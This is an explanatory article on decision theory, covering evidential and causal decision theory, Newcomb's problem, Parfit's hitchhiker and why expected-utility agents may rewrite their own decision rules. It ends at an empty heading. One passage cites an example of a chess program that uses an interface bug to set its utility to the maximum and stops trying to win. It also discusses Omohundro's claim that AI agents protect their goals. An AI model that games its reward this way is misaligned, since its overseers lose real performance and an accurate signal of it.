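# Why agents that maximise expected utility may want to rewrite themselves, and the decision theories built to prevent it

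## Choosing the action with the highest expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent here is anything that picks among actions, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the field starts from the rule that an agent should take the action with the best expected result. Much of the disagreement is about how to work out what an action's result would be.

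An agent that follows the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility can sometimes calculate, by that same rule, that it would do better following a different one. If the agent can change the rule it will use for later choices, which is called self-modification, it has a reason to do so even though its goals stay the same. Some philosophers keep the rule and look for ways the agent can bind itself in advance. Others, along with some computer scientists, have written new rules that start from the same expected utility calculation but are meant to leave the agent nothing to gain by switching.

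### The rule and its formula

The calculation has three steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. Compute the expected utility of each one, given what the agent knows now.
3. Take the action with the highest figure.

The naive rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mostly explains why a formal account of good decisions is not trivial, though it remarks that this rule makes it look so.

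Utility is a number that stands for how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is an average of such numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and P(o if a) is the probability that o happens if the agent takes action a. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products.

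The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. For her, passing without studying has a utility of 5, studying and passing 1, failing without studying −2, and studying and failing −8. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't.

- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

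So she should study, though not by a wide margin.

The probabilities in the formula have to depend on the action, and the word "if" marks that dependence. A student who ignores it might argue against studying: "Either I will pass or I will fail. If I pass, I would rather have 5 than 1, and if I fail, I would rather have −2 than −8, so in both cases I should not study." The argument is wrong because it holds the chance of passing constant, when studying raises it.

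### Two readings of "if"

An agent takes only one of the actions on its list, so to evaluate the others it has to suppose something that will not happen. It can do this in more than one way, and the choice determines what sort of dependence it considers. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates the difference with two sentences that philosophers have long used: "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have." Almost anyone will accept the first, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, but the second is easy to doubt because it requires a backup gunman. In the first sentence, we treat Oswald's innocence as news and revise our other beliefs to fit. In the second, we change what Oswald did, leave the earlier past alone, and ask how events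 would have gone from there.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first reading of the "if" in the formula, so P(o if a) becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which equals P(o and a) divided by P(a). The agent considers how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it had taken the action. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, summarises the resulting advice as taking the actions you would be glad to hear you had taken. P(o | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero, so an agent that is certain it will not take an action cannot evaluate that action.

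Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second reading of the "if" and weighs outcomes by what the action would bring about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a common way to make this exact. We draw each relevant fact as a point, with arrows running from causes to their effects. To evaluate an action, we erase every arrow leading into the point for the agent's choice and set that point to the action. We then follow the arrows leading out and recompute everything downstream, while everything else keeps its earlier probability. The erasing matters because a choice is normally a sign of its own causes, such as the agent's character or upbringing. Once the incoming arrows are gone, the choice carries no information about those causes.

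The student gets the same answer on both readings, since studying correlates with passing only because it helps her pass. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that EDT and CDT agree whenever the things that correlate with an action do so because the action causes them. They can disagree when the correlation has another source.

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. This is false, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers what someone who believed it ought to do. Suppose this person assigns a utility of 1 to smoking without getting cancer, 0 to neither smoking nor getting cancer, −9 to smoking and getting cancer, and −10 to getting cancer without smoking. The person thinks that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer.

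On the evidential reading, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and abstaining has 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. EDT favours abstaining. On the causal reading, we first erase the arrow from the gene to smoking, which makes the chance of cancer the same number, c, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10c and abstaining has −10c, so smoking is better by 1 for every value of c.

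Here the causal answer looks right to most people. The person either has the gene or lacks it, and giving up a pleasure will not change that. David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed CDT, described the evidential approach as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Such objections have considerably weakened support for EDT, and Soares and Fallenstein, who accept neither theory, describe CDT as the academic standard.

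### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case that divides the two theories favours the other one, at least if one judges by the money. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B or take both. A predictor who has been right about this choice 99% of the time in the past has already forecast what the agent will do. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty. She can no longer change what is in the boxes. The agent knows all of this.

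| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. An evidential agent treats its own choice as news about the forecast:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box, and the difference is not close.

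A causal agent draws the causal arrows and finds that its choice does not affect the forecast, so the probability p that box B is full is the same whatever it does. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p, so the agent doesn't need to estimate it.

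EDT favours taking one box even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let q be the predictor's accuracy. For an evidential agent, one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two boxes are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. These are equal at q = 0.5005, and above that EDT favours one box. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) shows that, in general, the switch comes at an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, the relevant accuracy is the average of the two rates.

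The predictor can easily foresee both calculations. She expects the evidential agent to take only box B, so she fills it, but she expects the causal agent to take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty. The evidential agent typically gets a million dollars and the causal agent gets a thousand, and the causal agent knows this will happen before it chooses.

People disagree, often confidently, about which of them chose well. Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and the philosopher Robert Nozick went through the letters that followed. He reported the results the next year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking one box and 37 for taking both, while the other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the terms of the puzzle. Nozick favoured taking both. Philosophers have argued about the problem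 for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

Some defenders of EDT have tried to solve the smoking problem by giving the agent more self-knowledge. A person who has noticed a craving to smoke already has evidence of a higher cancer risk, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to that evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential agent that reasons this way smokes, but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and so loses the million.

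A choice is a Newcomblike problem when its payoff depends on something that correlates with the agent's decision but is not caused by it, such as a prediction of that decision.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Lewis argued that the puzzle does not need a superhuman forecaster, which nobody expects to meet. The prediction could even be made during or after the choice, as long as the choice does not affect it. One good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of that person in the same situation and watch. If the million dollars depends directly on what the replica does, the puzzle becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players who each do better by acting selfishly but end up worse off when both do than if neither did.

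Soares and Fallenstein set up the version with exact copies. Two identical deterministic agents play once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each may cooperate or defect. The first agent's payoffs are these, and the second agent's mirror them:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent notes that its choice has no effect on the copy's, so it gives the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating then yields 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and defecting yields 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, just as taking two boxes was better by $1,000. The copy runs the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

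An evidential agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of what the copy will choose. It expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates, since the copy will also cooperate, and 1 if it defects, since the copy will also defect, so it cooperates.

The payoffs illustrate Lewis's point that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Each entry in the table is the sum of two amounts: 1 if the agent defects, whatever the other player does, and 2 if the other player cooperates. These correspond to the thousand dollars and the million. Their ratio, r, is one half, so by the formula (1 + r)/2, EDT switches to cooperating when the chance that both players choose alike exceeds 75%. Against a near-copy that makes the same choice nine times in ten, cooperating has an evidential value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

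Lewis concluded that a rational player defects, even against someone certain to decide alike, because the other player's choice does not depend on one's own. Soares and Fallenstein reject this conclusion. Two identical deterministic agents must choose alike, so the cells of the table in which one cooperates and the other defects describe situations that will never arise. The causal calculation still gives those cells weight, because it varies one agent's action while holding the other's fixed. Much of the disagreement between the theories is over whether this is a fault in CDT or simply what it means to ask about the effects of an action.

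### Where these questions came from

The physicist William Newcomb devised the two-box problem in 1960. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers as a case in which two accepted principles conflict. Maximising expected utility with conditional probabilities, the approach of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), favours taking one box, while the principle that one should never pass up an option that is better in every possible state of affairs favours taking both.

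CDT grew out of attempts to settle the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the formula should use the probability of a conditional sentence, "if I were to do this, that would happen", in place of a conditional probability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. They separated two quantities that earlier writers had run together, an act's value as news and its efficacy in getting the agent what it wants, and argued that only the second should guide choice. Lewis's own version, from 1981, does without such conditionals:

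EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. In Newcomb's problem, two hypotheses matter, "box B is full whatever I do" and "box B is empty whatever I do", and the sum is the same as it was with the arrows.

In 1982 Brian Skyrms, another of CDT's founders, remarked that the question of which decision method to use over a series of problems "is itself a decision problem" (quoted in Meacham 2010, *Binding and Its Consequences*). One can apply a sufficiently general rule to that question, and the answer may be a different rule.

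Choosing a decision method is rather theoretical for people, who cannot replace the way they deliberate, but a program with access to its own code can rewrite how it makes decisions. Someone else can also copy the program or read its code to predict what it will do, which makes Newcomblike problems much less unusual. From about 2009, a group of writers mostly outside academic philosophy studied agents of this kind. Wei Dai published a proposal in 2009. In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky asked, among other things, what an evidential or causal agent would do if rewriting its own decision procedure were one of its available actions.

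## How the incentive to self-modify arises

Suppose a causal agent learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The predictor has not yet examined the agent, which can still rewrite the rule it will use to choose. The agent evaluates rewriting the rule like any other action, by working out what it would cause.

### Newcomb's problem with a day's notice

The agent can keep CDT, or it can install a rule of taking only box B. If it keeps CDT, it will take both boxes tomorrow, and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, will very probably leave box B empty. If it installs the new rule, she will very probably put the million in box B. Today's choice determines the rule, the rule affects the prediction, and the prediction determines what goes in box B, so an agent using CDT counts the million as an effect of the rewrite.

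- Keep CDT: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Become a one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The difference is $979,000, so the agent should be willing to pay any amount below that to make the change. An evidential agent calculates the same two figures even when it is standing in front of the boxes, but the causal agent does so only beforehand, while its choice can still affect the prediction.

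Once the predictor has filled the boxes, an agent that hasn't already rewritten itself would refuse to do so, even for free. Rewriting can no longer affect what is in box B, so becoming a one-boxer would only cost the agent $1,000.

This is also why a good intention is not enough. An agent that still follows CDT tomorrow will redo the calculation, find that both boxes are better, and drop the intention. Yudkowsky imagines people who have acquired the ability to make resolutions that carry through with no chance to reconsider, perhaps to help them keep to diets. He argues that every decision theory would approve of using this ability to settle on one box before the predictor looks. (The replacement that CDT itself would pick is narrower than a general one-boxing rule, because it covers only predictions that the rewrite can still affect.)

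*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term "ex ante" for this earlier standpoint, which may be hypothetical. The ex ante optimal policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to before it faced the problem. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

The predictor's record alone does not determine what the rewrite is worth. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can decide which decision theory a population follows, and the same arithmetic applies to one agent choosing for itself. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT, rather than a one-boxing rule, raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. The one-boxing rule then does better by

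Δ × z − x

which is positive whenever Δ is greater than x/z. With a 99% predictor who responds fully to the rewrite, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the formula gives $979,000 again. Since x/z is only 0.001, the rewrite pays if it shifts the forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

But Δ can also be zero. A predictor might forecast quite accurately from an agent's age, sex and education, because people with different backgrounds tend to reason differently. A rewrite changes none of those facts, so it would not change her forecast, and the agent should keep CDT. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor with present-day methods could work similarly, by sorting people into categories such as "philosophy graduate student". A rewrite is useless against such a predictor unless it moves the agent into a different category.

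### Before and after the copying

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy works the same way, with the copying in place of the predictor's examination. Soares and Fallenstein give the agent two chances to rewrite itself:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. They play, and each gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect.

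At step 1 the program has not yet been copied, so the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself. If it stays with CDT, both programs will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

At step 3 the copy is a separate program, so the agent can't change it by modifying itself. By CDT's usual calculation, rewriting itself to cooperate would now lower the agent's payoff by 1, so it leaves its code unchanged. The copy does the same, and both defect.

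The agent wants the same thing at both steps, but its calculation holds different facts fixed. Soares and Fallenstein define an agent's "optimization target" as its preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. On their account, a causal agent's target drifts over time although its preferences do not, and CDT itself recommends giving something up to stop the drift.

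The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* opens by predicting that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. This is slightly stronger than the arithmetic supports, since the agent must expect problems of this kind and be able to edit itself without using too many resources.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The next case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, with figures from Yudkowsky and Soares, and involves no copy or mysterious predictor. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She offers to take the agent to the city if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She cannot enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. If she leaves the agent behind, it suffers a loss equivalent to $1,000,000.

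If the agent reaches the city, paying would cost it $1,000 and cause nothing good, so a causal agent does not pay. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it has been rescued and paying would indicate nothing except that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually notices.

If the agent can rewrite itself before the driver questions it, it can compare what happens if it does with what happens if it doesn't. This comparison assumes that the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, and that an agent that doesn't intend to pay will still promise to.

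- Keep the rule: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000
- Become an agent that pays: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

The rewrite is worth $979,010, but as in Newcomb's problem, it is worth nothing once the other party has decided. Many people who see nothing wrong with taking both boxes feel that a rational hitchhiker would pay, perhaps because paying looks like keeping one's word.

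### Evidential agents have the incentive too

An evidential agent doesn't need to rewrite itself for Newcomb's original problem or for a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, since it already takes one box in the first and cooperates in the second. The hitchhiker case does give it a reason to, because it learns what the driver decided before it has to act. In Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem, the agent also learns the predictor's decision before acting, because both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million dollars in box B only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing both boxes full.

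An evidential agent that sees two full boxes compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking one. Its choice is no longer news about box B, because it can see the money. It takes both, as a causal agent does, and the predictor can foresee that. On the day before, either agent would compare:

- Keep the rule: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Become an agent that leaves the thousand when both boxes are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

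The second line assumes that if the predictor errs and leaves box B empty, the agent takes the $1,000. The gain is $979,010, the same as in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent, because in each the agent receives something worth $1 million only if the other party expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. They attribute people's different reactions to framing.

According to Neal, supporters of both EDT and CDT widely agree that taking both transparent boxes is rational. He also finds such set-ups not entirely coherent. An agent could resolve to take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty, which would falsify any simple forecast of how many boxes it will take. Drescher's wording avoids this problem because his predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, and that forecast can be correct even if the agent never sees them.

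One-boxers have long taunted causal decision theorists with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that in cases like this one the taunt applies to EDT as well. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, to avoid free and accurate information about box B. If it could not see into the box, it would be back in the original problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000.

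Soares and Fallenstein devised a further case, evidential blackmail, in which only the evidential agent has to worry. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher, known to be honest, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher has also read the agent's code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a demand for $100 million. The agent receives that demand in just two situations:

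- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse

The message explains all this but doesn't reveal which of the two situations holds. An evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But the payment cannot prevent a scandal, because the scandal has already either happened or not.

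The agent could instead consider whether to pay before the researcher reads its code. An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. In the other 0.4%, it gets no message and loses $150 million on its shares. An agent that would refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal, and never pays.

- Expected loss of an agent that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
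- Expected loss of an agent that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

At this point the agent's choice of rule gives it no evidence about the scandal, so it uses 0.4% in both lines. EDT therefore recommends paying up to $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses. A causal agent would refuse anyway, so it has no reason to modify itself. Better self-knowledge, which some defenders of EDT rely on in the smoking problem, does not help here. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a similar letter about termites, in response to which an evidential agent pays even when it is certain that it will pay.

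A simpler threat does work on the causal agent. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher knows this from the agent's code and so releases the virus. If the agent had already modified itself to refuse, the researcher would not have released it.

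### When a rewrite pays

For a causal agent, the incentive depends on three conditions:

1. Someone responds to what the agent would do. The predictor, the driver and the blackmailers all do this, and the copy does so in the sense that it inherits the agent's rule.
2. The rewrite comes early enough to affect that response.
3. The agent would otherwise apply its rule afresh later on, treating the response as settled.

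The response must also depend on the change. Yudkowsky makes this point about a game in which one player benefits from giving up a later move only if the opponent knows about it. A private resolution could leave that player worse off, because the move would be gone while the opponent still expected it.

Defenders of CDT accept that timing matters. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem gives people ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes. He calls this crucial because thinking done earlier might causally influence the prediction, and then CDT and EDT might no longer disagree.

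The third condition can hold even if the agent's preferences never change. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want something different once he heard the Sirens, whereas the causal agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, both today and tomorrow. A causal theorist can therefore reply, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, that the agent is consistent, because deciding on one box today causes the predictor to fill box B, deciding on it tomorrow does not, and it is reasonable to evaluate two acts with different effects differently. Yudkowsky answers that the agent ends up with the same money whenever it makes the decision, provided the predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones. Both sides accept that the incentive exists, whether or not it counts against CDT.

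### The gum-chewing gene

The first condition explains why a correlation alone gives a causal agent no reason to change. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary study in which about 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with about 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Once the researchers separate people by whether they have the gene, gum turns out to be good for everyone:

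| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

This is a version of Solomon's problem, which has the same form as the smoking problem. The name comes from a story by Gibbard and Harper in which King Solomon considers sending for another man's wife. Rulers who do this tend to be uncharismatic and therefore to face revolts, but sending for the woman does not itself cause a revolt.

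At the moment of choice, a causal agent considers both the gum and the second box worth having, whatever is already fixed. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the gum problem and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he challenged one-boxers to say how it differs from cases like the gum problem.

Yudkowsky finds the difference by giving the agent advance notice. Let g be the probability that it has the gene. If it binds itself today to avoid gum, its chance of dying rises by 10 percentage points if it has the gene and by 3 if it lacks it, or

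0.10 × g + 0.03 × (1 − g)

on average. That is positive for every g, and tomorrow's calculation will be exactly the same. The binding does not alter the gene, and the gene does not respond to what the agent would do about gum. A causal agent would turn the offer down, though it would pay $979,000 for what looks like a similar offer in Newcomb's problem. Its own theory, applied a day earlier, separates two problems that it treats alike at the moment of choice.

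Evidential agents can have a reason to bind themselves even when nobody is predicting them. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. An experimenter gives each volunteer one of two sodas at random, and neither knows which. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it will later receive $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Each volunteer then picks an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

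After drinking, an evidential agent values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before the experimenter has assigned the sodas, committing to a flavour gives the agent no evidence about which soda it will get. Chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so the agent would bind itself to eat vanilla, even though nobody in the experiment responds to its disposition. Its preference reverses because the choice of flavour becomes evidence about the soda only after the agent has drunk it.

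### Changing the rule and changing the goal

An agent that turns itself into a one-boxer does so because it wants money, and it still wants money afterwards. There is a standard argument, however, that agents of this kind will avoid changing what they want.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves and, in doing so, to make their goals explicit as utility functions. They will also want to protect those functions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books, to which an arsonist suggests the goal of burning them. The agent can foresee that it would burn books if it adopted this goal. It evaluates that future with its current utility function and ignores how satisfied its later self would be. It declines because its current function rates burning books as a disaster.

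Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step their agent acts on the world and also chooses the policy it will follow next, a policy being a complete table of what to do after each possible course of events. The agent ranks its options by

V = E[u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …]

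Here u₁ is the agent's initial utility function, hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. E is the expected value, calculated on the correct assumption that any new policy the agent installs will make its later choices.

Both parts of this definition matter. If the agent instead judged each future step by the utility function it would have at that step, its best move would be to install a function that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers it can do this through a bug in its text interface, after which it no longer tries to win. If the agent used its present utility function but did not take into account that a new policy would govern its later choices, rewriting itself would seem to make no difference, and it might damage itself by accident.

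An agent that avoids both mistakes makes only harmless changes. If a new policy would make a worse choice than the old one, as measured by u₁, after some possible observation, then installing it would yield less in that case and no more in any other. Installing it therefore has a lower V than keeping the old policy, so the agent never does.

The theorem covers changes of policy as well as changes of utility function, but it does not rule out the $979,000 rewrite, because it assumes that the agent's observations depend on what the agent does in the world and never on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

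A predictor who can read the agent's code violates that assumption. The proof compares two policies after the same observations and gives those observations the same probabilities under each, but here the probabilities depend on the policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that sees both boxes full gets $1,000 more by taking both, but a policy of taking both cuts the chance of seeing them full from 99% to 1%. An agent that foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present utility function will therefore change its decision rule, for the same reason that it refuses to take up burning books.

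An agent may also want to change its goals when others respond to what those goals are. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that deters rivals by visibly adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention an agent that makes itself value honouring contracts so that others will deal with it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a destitute system that accepts payment to start caring about a marketer's products. Each of these agents approves the change according to the goals it has before making it.

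The hitchhiker could also get its ride this way, by acquiring a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs $1,000. An observer might not be able to tell whether it had changed its utility function or its decision rule. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that, at least for agents that cannot modify themselves further, any policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that assigns the maximum utility whenever the latest action conforms to the policy. But an agent that has changed only its decision rule would still prefer to keep the $1,000 when it reaches the city, even though it pays.

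## Keeping the standard rule and letting the agent bind itself

Defenders of CDT agree that an agent with a day's notice of Newcomb's problem should bind itself to take one box, if it can. They also hold that an agent already facing the boxes, with nothing to bind it, should take both, and that such an agent is unlucky but not irrational. They see no conflict between these two pieces of advice, and so no reason to replace the rule.

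### The dominance argument

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so the case for it does not depend on probabilities. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

The student who argued against studying used the same form of argument, and she went wrong because studying changes the chance of passing. Dominance reasoning therefore works only if the states are independent of the actions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between EDT and CDT to the kind of independence required. If we require probabilistic independence, the dominance argument fails in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's choice is evidence about box B, and we get EDT. If we require only causal independence, the argument succeeds and we get CDT.

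So dominance alone cannot settle the dispute, but a causal theorist can add another argument. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into box B and wants the agent to be as rich as possible. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes, and the agent knows this without asking her. Even an evidential agent would take both if she told it what she saw, just as it does when the boxes are transparent. But if she tells it nothing, it takes only box B, even though it knows that either answer would lead it to take both.

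The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote that textbook, states the general principle behind two-boxing in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021). If an agent knows of a specific alternative that would leave it better off, it should not choose the act it was considering. One-boxers knowingly break this principle, because they can say which alternative would leave them better off and by how much.

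### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causal agents leave with a thousand dollars while one-boxers leave with a million. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million in the box when they chose, because the predictor had set the money aside for people she expected to choose irrationally. Lewis took from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for the irrational behaviour she predicts, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". He preferred "pre-rewarded", since the money is there before the irrational act and is not caused by it.

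Schwarz's 2021 blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* illustrates the reply with a dinner for decision theorists. The host lets anyone with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, but offers supporters of EDT only rotten rat meat or stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory. In the same way, a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 took the smaller of the two sums available, since two-boxing would have yielded $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 took the larger, since one-boxing would have yielded nothing. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, also distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, and considers this a good response on behalf of CDT.

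Lewis did not think it would convert anybody. He had hoped everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrationality pay, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that she will fill box B only if she expects a choice that is irrational by evidential standards. For an evidential agent, taking one box is better when it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

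- Suppose that taking one box is irrational. The predictor then fills the box for one-boxers, so taking one box raises the probability of the million from about 0 to about 1, which makes it rational.
- Suppose that taking both boxes is irrational. She then fills the box for two-boxers, which makes taking both rational.
- Suppose that neither is irrational because they are exactly tied. She then never fills the box, so taking both is better by $1,000 and there is no tie.

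Each supposition contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot do what she has announced. Expecting a large reward to accompany an act makes the act rational by evidential standards. One-boxers can therefore deny the moral without contradicting themselves, and Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

Meacham finds the standard reply unsatisfying for much the same reason. It shows that causal theorists are consistent, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't weaken the idea that riches are a sign of good decisions. To weaken that idea, causal theorists need cases where the same taunt applies to evidential agents, such as the one with transparent boxes.

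Frank Arntzenius gave another example in 2008, in which causal agents end up with more money. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears. If it hears that it will win, it prefers to win $2, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers to lose $1. Over ten games it can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves it $7 down. A causal agent ignores the announcement, because its bet has no effect on the game, and backs the Yankees every time. It can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves it $7 up.

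Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies that we should judge a choice by what the agent can foresee from its evidence at the time. An agent that knows it will win foresees more money from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this amounts to grading decision rules by whether they agree with EDT. He instead compares agents while holding fixed everything outside their control, including what is in box B, and two-boxers then always finish $1,000 ahead. But he admits he has no neutral justification for this either, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the same dispute as a dialogue in which the two-boxer has to go through familiar formulations of CDT to explain which comparison would be fair.

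The reply about rewarded irrationality therefore protects CDT from refutation without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

### Rational irrationality

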